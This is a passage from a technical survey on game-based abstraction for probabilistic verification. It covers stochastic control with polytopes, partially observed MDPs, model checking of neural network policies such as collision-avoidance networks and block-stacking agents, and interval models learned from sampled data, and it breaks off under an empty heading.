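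| File system, 50 servers | 1.000 | 44,916 | over 300:00 | 3 | 50:15 |
| File system, 30 servers, hardware disaster | 0.950 | 16,156 | 162:01 | 2,412 | 129:37 |
| Processor grid, 2 tasks, queue empty | 0.993 | 2,508 | 5:37 | 394 | 8:00 |
| Polling, 3 places per queue, 3 request types | 0.291 | 14,322 | 1:38 | 5,969 | 2:05 |

In eight of the 18 models, the probability is 1 to three decimal places. A coarse partition is enough to show this, so the final games have 3 to 13 states and the loop was much faster than direct computation. In the other ten, the abstraction is only 1.9 to 6.7 times smaller than the model, and the loop was slower than direct computation in nine of them. All the models are small compared with those in the earlier experiments, because dividing time into steps makes even direct computation slow.

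### Continuous positions and controls

A vehicle's position and speed are real numbers, and so are the forces that a controller can apply. Svoreňová, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems*, study systems that follow the equation

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time *t*, $u_t$ is the controller's input, $w_t$ is a bounded random disturbance, and *A* and *B* are fixed matrices. The task is to find all the starting states from which some controller meets a requirement with probability 1. The requirement may be to reach a region, or to ensure that certain goals keep recurring if certain events do.

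The groups are polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as rectangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The initial polytopes come from the linear conditions in the requirement. For each polytope, the method sorts the inputs into classes by which polytopes they might lead to. The MDP player, here the controller, picks a class, and the abstraction player then chooses the exact state in the polytope and the exact input in the class.

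This would leave the abstraction player with infinitely many distributions. But because the requirement must hold with probability 1, the game only needs to record which polytopes have a non-zero chance of coming next. There are finitely many such sets of polytopes, and the game can treat the polytopes in each set as equally likely. This simplification cannot be used to check whether a controller succeeds with probability at least, say, 0.9. For such questions, Svoreňová and colleagues point to earlier work that used interval MDPs, though only for systems with finitely many inputs and finite-time requirements.

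The game sorts the polytopes into three classes.

| Result for a polytope | Condition in the game |
|---|---|
| Every state has a suitable controller | The controller wins with probability 1 against every abstraction player |
| No state has a suitable controller | The two players cannot win with probability 1 even if they cooperate |
| Undecided | Neither condition holds |

The game needs its chance step even though it ignores the exact probabilities. Suppose a controller can keep trying to reach a region, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. The controller eventually succeeds with probability 1, but an opponent who controlled the disturbance could make every attempt fail. Without the chance step, the method could wrongly conclude that no controller exists.

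**Positive refinement** enlarges the set of polytopes where the controller wins. In one example, the state is a point in a box 4 units wide and 2 units high, and the goal is the right half of the box. An input can move the point by up to 1 unit in each direction, with an error of up to 0.1. From a horizontal position of at least 1.1, some input is certain to reach the goal in one step, so the refinement splits the box at 1.1. Because the controller in the game picks a class of inputs rather than a single input, the refinement also divides the inputs into smaller sets and, for each set, separates out the states from which every input in the set works. For the set that moves the point right by 0.55 to 1 and up by 0.1 to 0.55, these are the states with a horizontal position of at least 1.55 and a height of at most 1.35.

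**Negative refinement** enlarges the set of polytopes where the controller cannot win by separating out the states from which every input has some chance of leading to a losing polytope. In the case study, the state is a position between −5 and 5 and a velocity between −3 and 3, and the controller can change the velocity by at most 1 per step. If position and velocity add up to more than 5.4, the position may pass 5 even under full braking, so the controller cannot win from these states.

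Svoreňová and colleagues also give an example in which they say refinement never ends, but a finite partition is enough for the requirement they state. The state is a point in a 3 × 3 square, and the controller must eventually reach the unit square in the middle, with disturbances of up to 0.5 in each direction. Only one input is certain to land there in a single step, and it is different for every starting point. However, a controller that aims roughly at the middle stays inside the large square and can try again, so it succeeds with probability 1 without knowing its exact position. Their argument does work if the controller must stay in the middle square forever, because every state then needs its own exact input and no finite partition can settle the question.

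In the case study, the controller had to bring both position and velocity between −1 and 1. The games stayed small but took a long time to build.

| Game | States | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial partition | 13 | 27 | 3 seconds |
| After one refinement | 85 | 712 | 7 minutes |
| After two refinements | 131 | 1,262 | 19 minutes |
| After three refinements | 250 | 2,724 | 56 minutes |

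Most of the computation goes into finding which sets of polytopes an input can lead to, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of polytopes. A simpler algorithm that works directly on the polytopes found all winning states in under two seconds, but it does not produce a controller and handles only requirements to reach a region. Svoreňová and colleagues conclude that their design would be too slow for richer requirements, such as visiting several places repeatedly.

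### Hidden states

In a partially observed MDP, the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the full state. For example, a robot may know its own position exactly but see only nearby obstacles. The best policy generally depends on the agent's belief, a probability for each possible hidden state, which the agent updates after every observation. Even a model with few states can have infinitely many beliefs.

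Winterer, Junges and colleagues avoided beliefs in their work on robot motion planning by letting the opponent in a game choose the hidden state. They grouped states that produce the same observation. The agent, as the MDP player, picks an action, and the abstraction player then picks any state consistent with the observation. The agent must move first, as in the menu-based game, because it cannot react to a state it does not see.

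There can be far fewer such groups than states. On a 20 × 20 grid, a robot and one obstacle have 400 × 400 = 160,000 joint positions. If the robot sees only the 5 × 5 square around it, each robot position needs at most 25 groups for a visible obstacle and one for an obstacle out of sight, which gives at most 10,400 groups in all. The abstraction player also has few options when the obstacle is out of sight. An obstacle far outside the square stays unseen after any single move, so all these positions lift to the same distribution over groups.

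Solving the game gives a policy that assigns one action to each observation, so it needs no memory or beliefs. By the same argument as before, this policy achieves in the real system at least the lower bound on the maximum probability.

That guarantee can be far too low, because when the obstacle is out of sight, the abstraction player may place it in any unseen cell and choose a different one in the next round. An obstacle that disappeared to the west can turn up in the east one step later. The game keeps the probabilities of each single move but loses the information about where the obstacle is likely to be.

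Suppose a robot has to cross one cell of a ten-cell loop patrolled by an obstacle it cannot see. At each step the obstacle stays where it is with probability 0.5 or moves to each neighbouring cell with probability 0.25. If it is equally likely to start in any cell, it remains so, and the robot collides with it with probability 0.1. In the game, the abstraction player puts the obstacle in the crossing cell just before the robot moves, and it stays there with probability 0.5. The guaranteed probability of a safe crossing is therefore 0.5, while the true probability is 0.9. For five crossings, each with its own obstacle, the guarantee is about 0.03, while the true probability is 0.59.

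The policy itself is no worse in this example, since the robot has only one way to go. A user can often find out how good a policy is by checking it on the original model, if that model is small enough. According to PRISM's list of engines, the engine that stores states explicitly is sometimes the only option for partially observed MDPs.

A game can also lead the agent to ignore useful information. For example, a robot faces two doors, and a fixed obstacle is equally likely to be behind either one. The robot can open a door, or it can look through a window that shows whether the left door is blocked and then return.

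| Method | Probability of getting through |
|---|---|
| Best policy with memory | 1 |
| Best policy that uses only the current observation | 0.5 |
| Guarantee from the game | 0 |
| Guarantee after splitting the position in front of the doors by what the robot last saw | 1 |

With memory, the robot can look first and then take the free door. Without memory, it cannot use what it saw, so it can do no better than guess. The result is even worse in the game, because the abstraction player puts the obstacle behind whichever door the robot opens.

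As the last row shows, refinement has to split groups by something the robot knows, such as its earlier observations. Splitting a group by the position of the obstacle would make the game more precise, but the robot could not follow the resulting policy because it cannot tell the new groups apart. Once the game records that the left door was blocked, the abstraction player can no longer move the obstacle to the right.

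Remembering observations doesn't help with the patrolling obstacle, because the robot never sees anything that narrows down the obstacle's position. However long the robot waits, all ten cells remain possible, and the abstraction player can still choose the worst one. To close that gap, the model must store how likely each cell is, which brings back the beliefs that the game was meant to avoid.

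## Checking a neural network policy in a hand-written environment

In many systems the policy already exists, and the task is to determine how safe it is. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, usually stores its policy in a neural network, a formula with thousands or more adjustable numbers (weights). The network computes a score for each action from the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In the cases below, a person has written the model of the environment as equations of motion or as a program, including the probabilities of faults and disturbances. The results hold only for that model.

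*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of single decisions from checks of whole runs. A single-decision check can prove that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, but it cannot give the probability that a run ends in a collision, because small errors can add up and the policy's actions determine which states it reaches later.

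### A fixed policy leaves only chance

If the policy is fixed and the environment behaves purely at random, the concrete system is a Markov chain, so the minimum and maximum failure probabilities are equal.

If the model is finite, a tool can build this chain directly. COOL-MC, which connects trained policies to Storm, starts in the initial state, evaluates the network there, adds only the successors of the chosen action, and repeats this for every new state (*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, 2026). States the policy never reaches take up no memory. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) does the same for stochastic policies.

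*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies this approach to a sepsis treatment policy, and *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper named after the tool, applies it to a maintenance policy for a network of bridges. The sepsis model is small enough to check in full, which also gives the minimum and maximum over all policies for comparison.

The size of the network hardly matters here, because the tool evaluates the network only once per state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) even uses a language model as the policy, as long as its choice depends only on the current state.

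The approach fails when the chain is too large or when the system can start anywhere in a continuous region, because there are then infinitely many chains. In these cases, the verifier has to analyze whole regions of states at once.

### From a region to a list of actions

A verifier can abstract a neural policy in five steps:

1. Divide the state space into regions, such as boxes.
2. For each region, compute bounds on the network's scores.
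3. List every action that could have the highest score somewhere in the region.
4. Let the abstraction player choose from this list, and solve the resulting model.
5. Split the regions where the bounds are too loose, and repeat.

As an example, a delivery robot approaches a crossing. Its network reads the distance *x* in metres and has two hidden neurons, each using the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The score for driving on is max(*x* − 1, 0) and the score for braking is max(3 − *x*, 0). The robot brakes if the scores are equal.

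| Region | Score for driving on | Score for braking | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | drive on, brake |
| 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | brake |
| 2 < *x* ≤ 4 | above 1, up to 3 | 0 to below 1 | drive on |

A cyclist is also approaching, and slows down with probability 0.9. The next table gives the probability of a collision.

| Distance and action | Cyclist slows | Cyclist does not slow | Average |
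|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 m, brake | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Up to 2 m, drive on | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Over 2 m, brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over 2 m, drive on | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Before the split, the abstraction records only that the robot is within 4 metres and allows either action. The highest collision probability is 0.25, from driving on when close, and the lowest is 0, from braking when far away. The bounds [0, 0.25] are too loose to prove that the collision probability is at most 0.05. After the split, each region has one possible action, and the bounds are exactly 0.01 and 0.02.

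The trained robot never produces the extremes 0 and 0.25. They arise because a list of actions does not record which action the network takes in which position. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, accept this loss of information and assume that any listed action may occur in any state of a region. A tool can avoid this loss by keeping the region as one abstract state and letting the abstraction player choose a piece of it, together with the network's action there. This gives [0.01, 0.02] for the region.

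Step 2 can also add actions that the network never takes. Suppose one score is *h* and another is *h* + 0.1, where *h* lies between 0 and 1. The second score is always higher, but the ranges [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1] overlap, so a method that compares only the ranges lists both actions. The result remains valid but is looser. Exact methods avoid this but need much more computation, because deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given output somewhere in a region is NP-hard.

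### One player is enough for a random environment

If the environment is random, the concrete system has no nondeterministic choices, so an ordinary MDP is enough for both bounds. Regions that lie partly inside the failure set must count as failures for the upper bound and as safe for the lower one.

If the policy itself is random, an interval MDP can take the place of the plain one. Such a network usually turns its scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

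$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

An action's probability is highest when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible. If there are two actions, the first with a score in [1, 2] and the second with a score in [0, 1], the first action's probability is between $e/(e+e) = 0.5$ and $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$.

For a fixed policy in a random environment, the choices of both players in the interval MDP come from the abstraction, so both must minimise to give a lower bound. Bacci and Parker (2022) note in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the value is not necessarily a lower bound if one player maximises and the other minimises. In the robot example, the maximising player would choose the piece beyond 2 metres and get 0.02, although the true value within 2 metres is 0.01.

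### When the environment has choices

The second player becomes useful again when the environment can make choices, for example because it contains another agent, a scheduler or an attacker. If no one knows how often the cyclist slows down, the concrete system becomes an MDP with the cyclist as the MDP player. The abstraction player still picks the robot's position, which determines the network's action.

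Within 2 metres the robot brakes, and the cyclist can make the collision probability 0 or 0.1. Beyond 2 metres the robot drives on, and the cyclist can make this probability 0 or 0.2. If all positions up to 4 metres form one abstract state, the two methods give the following bounds.

| Quantity | Single merged player | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum collision probability | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0] |
| Maximum collision probability | [0, 0.2] | [0.1, 0.2] |

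Merging the two players is again enough to prove a safety claim, such as "whatever the cyclist does, the collision probability is at most 0.2". Keeping the players separate also shows that a careless cyclist can cause a collision with probability at least 0.1 from any position in the region, so the policy is unsafe if the permitted probability is below 0.1.

### Experiments on trained controllers

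In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) introduced MOSAIC, a method they described as closest in spirit to game-based abstraction. The only randomness is a fault that makes the controller carry out an action twice, with probability 0.2. For each action, MOSAIC splits a box of states into pieces until the network either always or never picks that action within each piece. It then computes a box that contains every possible next state and continues from there, up to a fixed number of steps. The result is an ordinary MDP, which PRISM solves for the maximum failure probability.

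The experiments used a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. On the pendulum, refinement split the starting regions with high bounds on the failure probability. After 50 refinement steps, the method had found new regions where the probability of failing within seven steps is exactly 0. The abstraction grew from about 160,000 to 225,000 states.

In 2022, Bacci and Parker turned to policies that choose actions at random in deterministic environments. Their regions could be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes with flat sides. The tool used integer programming to bound the network's scores, and split regions until the probability of every action varied by less than a chosen limit within each region. To decide where to split a region, it first sampled the policy at 1,000 points there.

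The table shows results from both papers. "3 × 64" means three hidden layers with 64 neurons each.

| System | State variables | Network | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with faults (2020) | 2 | 3 × 64 | 7 | differs by starting region | about 50 |
| Cart and pole with faults (2020) | 4 | 3 × 64 | 7 | differs by starting region | about 30 |
| Bouncing ball, small starting region (2022) | 2 | 2 × 32 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
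| Bouncing ball, large starting region (2022) | 2 | 2 × 32 | 20 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control (2022) | 4 | 2 × 64 | 7 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum (2022) | 2 | 2 × 64 | 6 | 0.057 | 69 |

Because these methods give only upper bounds, the cruise-control result does not show whether the policy ever fails. Different settings gave bounds from 0.031 to 0.62 for the same problem, all valid. The bounds also depended on the shape of the regions. For the ball with the large starting region, rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 because they grew so large that they overlapped the unsafe states. With octagons and the same settings, the method proved that the policy never fails within 20 steps.

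Katz and colleagues checked networks that warn pilots of possible collisions. The networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that uses a large table of optimised advice. The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advice. Each of the nine possible previous pieces of advice has its own network, with five layers of 25 neurons.

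Each second, the other aircraft accelerates up, accelerates down or keeps its speed, with equal probability. The pilot responds to the previous advice instead of the current advice, and in 20 per cent of cases accelerates in the wrong direction. The model checker computes an upper bound on the probability that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when the time runs out.

Katz and colleagues start with a single cell that covers all the inputs, and split any cell where the network may give more than one piece of advice. They evaluate the network at a cell's corners first, because if the advice differs between two corners, that is enough to know the cell needs splitting.

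| Way of splitting | Time with one input fixed (seconds) | Time for the full model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal small cells everywhere | 235.5 | 16,000 (estimate) |
| Split in every dimension | 21.9 | 2,500.3 |
| Use the corners to choose dimensions | 5.5 | 655.6 |

These times cover only listing the possible advice. The next step assigns the whole probability of each random outcome to the worst cell it might reach. This loses further precision, because the worst cases for different outcomes may require different starting points within the same cell. The tool therefore also splits cells during value iteration, wherever the possible next cells or actions have very different values.

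### Predicate abstraction of a policy

A separate line of work groups states by predicates, in models whose variables are integers. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) abstracts only the steps that the policy allows. A step between two groups exists if, in some state of the first group, the network picks an action that can lead to the second. The formula for the SMT solver therefore has to include the whole network, with a non-linear constraint for every ReLU. Looser tests avoid many of these slow queries.

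This first version checks whether the policy can ever reach an unsafe state, treating every random outcome as possible regardless of its probability. The user also had to supply the predicates, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out.

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice of predicates with a refinement loop, still without probabilities. An abstract run to an unsafe state can be spurious because the environment does not allow it, or because the network would take a different action along the way. In the second case, the tool finds a state in which the network takes the required action and a state that the run can reach, and adds a predicate that separates them. In their experiments, no other approach proved any policy safe.

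Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, added probabilities. Their method has no limit on the number of steps and allows an environment with choices. A single adversary makes both the environment's choices and those created by the abstraction, so the abstract model gives only an upper bound on the maximum failure probability.

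The lower bound comes from counterexamples, as in probabilistic CEGAR. The runs in a counterexample must all be possible from the same real starting state, or their probabilities cannot be added. For example, if two runs each have probability 0.3, but one needs three blocks on the table at the start and the other needs four, the abstract total is 0.6, while the runs give a lower bound of no more than 0.3 for any single real starting state. The tool first checks whether the environment allows the runs and only then includes the network, because queries that include the network are much slower.

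The experiments covered 32 combinations of task and policy, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory each. In the block-stacking tasks, blocks sometimes fall onto the table, and the policy fails if too many lie there. The results table shows a selection of these combinations, for policies with two hidden layers.

| Task | Neurons per layer | Bounds on the maximum failure probability | Time (seconds) |
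|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 |
| 4 blocks | 32 | [0.25, 0.27] | 33 |
| 4 blocks | 64 | [0.17, 0.19] | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks | 32 | [0.27, 0.30] | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks | 16 | [0.95, 1] | 454 |
| Sliding puzzle with 8 tiles | 32 | [0.1, 1] | stopped at the limit |
| Package transport | 32 | [0.1, 1] | stopped at the limit |

The method finished on 16 of the 32 instances. In ten of those 16, it found that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95. The lowest failure probability it established was between 0.17 and 0.19. The experiments show that the method can measure how bad a policy is, but not that it can prove a small failure probability, such as one in a thousand, which a safety case usually needs.

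Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Only Storm's explicit engine solved any instance within the limits, taking 180 seconds on a six-block task that the new method solved in under 80. Storm's game-based abstraction engine also failed. This is little evidence of how well games work as an abstraction for neural policies, because the translation made each neuron's value a program variable and the engine had no special way to handle a network.

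### What limits the size

In 2022, Bacci and Parker reached 6, 7 and 20 steps, typically the most their tool could handle within three hours. The tool is limited because it adds new regions to the abstraction at each step. Katz and colleagues use one set of cells for the whole run, so their encounters can last 40 steps without needing 40 times as many cells. Vinzent and colleagues have no step limit. Long runs still tend to loosen the bounds, because every step can add error.

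Network size affects how long each query takes. On the task with four blocks, the time rose from 33 to 7,553 seconds when the layers were widened from 32 to 64 neurons, and almost none of it was spent on counterexamples. The two policies were trained separately and have different failure probabilities, so network size may not explain the whole difference.

The hardest limit to avoid is the number of state variables, which affects how many queries the verifier needs. In the aircraft model, letting the one fixed input vary made the fastest method 119 times slower. Splitting cells only where the network's decision changes helps greatly, but in the worst case the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Katz and colleagues say that their method will not scale well to inputs such as images.

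*Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) handles a 12-dimensional quadcopter model, but without a neural policy. A conventional controller follows a reference signal, and the MDP covers only the choice of the next reference. This suggests that a designer can make a system easier to verify by limiting the learned part to a small set of high-level choices.

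Networks with memory are even harder to verify, because their actions depend on everything they have observed. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses random sampling to estimate how often such policies misbehave, which gives statistical confidence but not a guaranteed bound. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck for checks of whole runs and say the field has no standard benchmarks for them.

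The pendulums and the blocks are toy systems. The aircraft networks are the largest realistic case in these experiments, and they address a real task with a plausible model of pilot error. But each has only about 3,000 weights and four continuous inputs, and the model covers only vertical manoeuvres against a single other aircraft. Far larger networks, including language models, have been checked only in environments small enough for a tool to visit every state that the policy can reach.

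## Checking against an environment model learned from data

The checks on neural policies described so far used a hand-written environment model, but for many systems nobody can write one. The grip of a tyre on a wet road, for example, depends on too many details, so engineers measure it. A verifier can build a model from such measurements by recording transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and counting how often each outcome occurs. The resulting probabilities contain statistical error, which a sound check must account for along with the agent's choices and the grouping of states.

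### Giving the error to a player

In the five-state example, suppose that the success probability of "try" in a2 is estimated from trials and all the other probabilities are known exactly. The estimate is 0.8, and the true value lies between 0.75 and 0.85 with 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives the number of trials needed as ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738.

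The abstraction player chooses the value between 0.75 and 0.85, because that player already represents everything the verifier does not know. If the MDP player chose it, that player would take 0.85, and the tool would report that some policy succeeds with probability at least 0.85, even though the best policy might reach only 0.75. Chance cannot choose it either, because nobody knows a distribution over the possible values.

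The abstraction player now picks a concrete state and, for each action available there, a distribution that fits the intervals. As long as it can choose a distribution for each action separately, the result would be the same if it waited to see the MDP player's action, because it can prepare the worst distribution for every action in advance.

| Groups of working states | Bounds on a1's minimum | Bounds on a1's maximum |
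|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, a3} | [0, 0.2] | [0.2, 0.85] |
| {a1, a2}, {a3} | [0, 0.2] | [0.5, 0.85] |
| {a1}, {a2}, {a3} | [0.2, 0.2] | [0.75, 0.85] |

In the last row every state has its own group, so the gap of 0.1 comes from the data alone. A refinement loop with a tolerance of 0.05 would have no groups left to split. A tool can detect this by comparing the abstraction player's choices for the two bounds. If the player picks the same states for both and only the probabilities differ, the tool needs more trials instead of smaller groups. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many trials.

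He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, describe the same idea without the grouping, as a game between an agent and an adversary called nature. How tight the bounds are depends on how much freedom nature has. For instance, the true success probability in a2 is one fixed number, but the abstraction player may pick a new value on every visit. This doesn't loosen the bounds when the question is whether a run ever reaches the target, because an optimal player can make the same choice at a vertex every time. With a limit on the number of steps, the worst value may depend on how many steps remain, so the bounds can become looser.

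Treating errors as independent can also lose precision. Suppose a run succeeds only if two steps both succeed, the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The true success probability is between 0.24 and 0.25, but a player who picks the two steps' probabilities separately can make it anything from 0.16 to 0.36.

Intervals that start at 0 are a special case. If a robot keeps trying to open a door and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, it eventually gets through with probability 1. If the interval is [0, 0.1], the opponent can pick 0 every time, so the guaranteed probability is 0. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls a model stable if every transition that can occur has a lower bound above 0. To check requirements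 about endless runs, such as "visit the charger again and again", verifiers use automata, small machines that track progress towards the requirement. Automata that are correct for ordinary MDPs remain correct for stable interval models, but unstable models need stronger automata designed for games.

Bahmani and colleagues also translate an interval MDP into an ordinary stochastic game, in which the opponent picks a corner of the set of distributions that fit the intervals. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors. For example, an action with 21 possible successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, has 3,879,876 corners. Solvers can avoid listing them with the method described earlier for interval MDPs.

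If the environment contains other agents, modeling the error in the learned probabilities requires no additional player as long as the agents' goals are directly opposed. He and Parker let the opponent also choose the transition probabilities within their error bounds, which leaves a two-player game. They added the method to PRISM-games and found that solving these games took about as long as solving the same games with exact probabilities. Their method requires the lower bound on the probability of every possible transition to be above 0.

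### How model error adds up over a run

Some methods measure how far a learned model is from the environment and then correct the final answer. Let *e* be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the learned and true distributions over next states. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of next states.

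Two distributions at distance *e* overlap enough for a pair of draws, one from each, to coincide with probability 1 − *e*. Now run one policy in the learned model and in the true environment, from the same starting state, with the draws paired in this way. While the two runs coincide, the policy sees the same history and picks the same action in both. They therefore stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − *e*, and for *H* steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. An event that depends only on the first *H* steps can turn out differently only if the runs have separated, so

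$$\left| P_{\text{learned}} - P_{\text{true}} \right| \;\le\; 1 - (1-e)^H.$$

The inequality holds for every policy, and therefore also for the minimum and the maximum over all policies.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | above 0.999 |

An error of 0.001 per step can thus change a probability over 100 steps by about 0.095. The formula is exact for a machine that fails with probability *e* at each step in reality and never fails in the model, but it is often too pessimistic. In the five-state example, a run contains at most one attempt from a2, so an error of 0.05 there changes the result by at most 0.05, while the formula gives 0.143 for three steps. Intervals assign each error to the transition where it occurs, and solving the game then determines how much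 it affects the result.

Verifying a small failure probability requires a very accurate model. To keep the total error over 100 steps below 0.001, the error per step has to be below about 0.00001. Even if a particular failure never happens in the data, showing that its probability is below 0.00001 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 trials, and the verifier needs that many for every state-action pair.

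### Intervals built from samples

Counting outcomes for each group of states does not give valid intervals. The frequency estimates an average over the group, weighted by where the samples began, but the abstraction player's range must hold for every state in the group. Suppose a2 and a3 share a group and have true success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If 900 of 1,000 recorded attempts began in a2 and 100 in a3, about 74 per cent succeed, and the usual confidence interval is roughly [0.70, 0.78], which contains neither true probability. More data from the same source would only narrow the interval around 0.74.

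Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, get such a range by assuming a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the next state can change as the current state changes. With a constant of 1, two states that are 0.5 apart land at most 0.5 apart under the same action and the same random disturbance. Their method divides the state space into a grid and then, for each grid region and each action:

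1. collects the samples that began in that region;
2. widens each landing point to a box that contains every point where any state of the region could have landed under the same disturbance;
3. counts, for each destination, the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that touch it;
4. turns the first count into a lower bound on the probability and the second into an upper bound, allowing for statistical error.

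If a region runs from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz constant is 1, and a sample starts at 0.4 and lands at 2.3, then the furthest state in the region is 0.6 from the sample's start, so the box runs from 1.7 to 2.9. The box touches the cells [1, 2) and [2, 3) but lies inside neither, so it raises both upper bounds and no lower bound. On a uniform grid, a constant of 1 or more makes every box at least as wide as a cell, so all the cells' lower bounds are 0 and the model is unstable.

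Each interval accounts for both the grouping of states and the statistical error, and the policy's opponent picks from it. The total risk of a wrong interval, 5 per cent in the experiments, has to be divided among all the intervals. For the smallest test system, a mass moving along a line, the method computes about 11.8 million bounds, so each may be wrong with a probability of about 4 in a billion. If none of 1,000 samples lands in a cell, the upper bound on the probability of reaching it is still about 1.9 per cent. With 25,000 samples the bound falls to 0.08 per cent, but it never reaches 0, because a finite data set cannot show that a transition is impossible. In return, the guarantee holds for all policies together, so a designer can choose the best policy using the same data.

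The number of intervals limits how many state variables the method can handle. With κ cells on each of *n* axes and |*A*| actions, an ordinary interval MDP needs up to $2\kappa^{2n}|A|$ bounds. Nazeri and colleagues store separate intervals for each axis, which takes $2n\kappa^{n+1}|A|$ bounds. Their approach requires the random disturbances on different axes to be independent.

They compared the two versions on five simulated systems. The task was to reach a goal region, in one case while avoiding obstacles. The table gives the lower bound on the probability of success from the starting state, in per cent, for 1,000 and 25,000 samples per region and action.

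| System | State variables | Regions | One interval per region: 1,000 / 25,000 | Intervals per axis: 1,000 / 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 2 | 2,601 | 90.1 / 99.6 | 91.8 / 99.7 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 40,000 | 35.0 / 89.3 | 49.4 / 90.8 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,000 | 7.4 / 88.8 | 9.4 / 90.2 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 125,000 | 0.1 / 86.1 | 26.8 / 92.2 |
| Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | out of memory | 50.2 / 86.8 |

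For the planar robot, the intervals per axis take 3.4 gigabytes, while ordinary intervals would take 80 gigabytes. In the largest run, building the abstraction took about two and a quarter hours on a personal computer.

The amount of data is a greater obstacle than the memory. Taking 25,000 samples for each of the planar robot's nine actions in each of 810,000 regions requires about 182 billion transitions. Each step lasts one second, so a single real robot would need nearly 5,800 years to record them. Even 1,000 samples per region and action would take more than 200 years. The experiments drew the samples from simulators, but the method did not use the simulators' equations.

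The grid stays fixed, and Nazeri and colleagues list adaptive partitioning as a possible way to reduce the number of samples needed. A finer partition never loosens a bound when the probabilities are exact, but when they are estimated from samples, splitting a group in two also divides its data and can make the bounds worse. If each half keeps 369 of 738 trials, the half-width of its interval grows from 0.05 to 0.07. A tool could collect new samples after each split, or keep the tighter of the old and new bounds, provided that the allowed risk covers both sets of intervals.

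### What the certificate covers

The result for the planar robot applies to one environment, one starting state and one requirement. According to the certificate, the chosen policy succeeds with probability at least 0.868. The procedure behind the certificate produces a false result for at most one data set in 20, but the certificate doesn't show whether this data set is one of them.

If a region has no samples for some action, every transition interval for that region and action is [0, 1]. The opponent may then send the system anywhere, so the certificate remains valid but becomes weak. A wrong assumption is more dangerous because it makes the certificate invalid without making its bounds looser. If a region contains a patch of ice that no sample covers, a Lipschitz constant measured on dry road is too small, and the intervals can exclude what happens on the ice. A gust that pushes the robot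 along both axes at once violates the assumption of independent disturbances. A variable missing from the state, such as motor temperature, can also make the recorded frequencies misleading.

The certificate also no longer holds as stated if the environment changes. For example, if worn tyres alter the distribution over next states by 0.001 at each step, then by the error formula a certified success probability of 0.868 for a task of at most 100 steps falls to about 0.77. A large enough change makes the certificate useless, and the original data cannot show that the environment has changed.

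### Learned models with a measured distance

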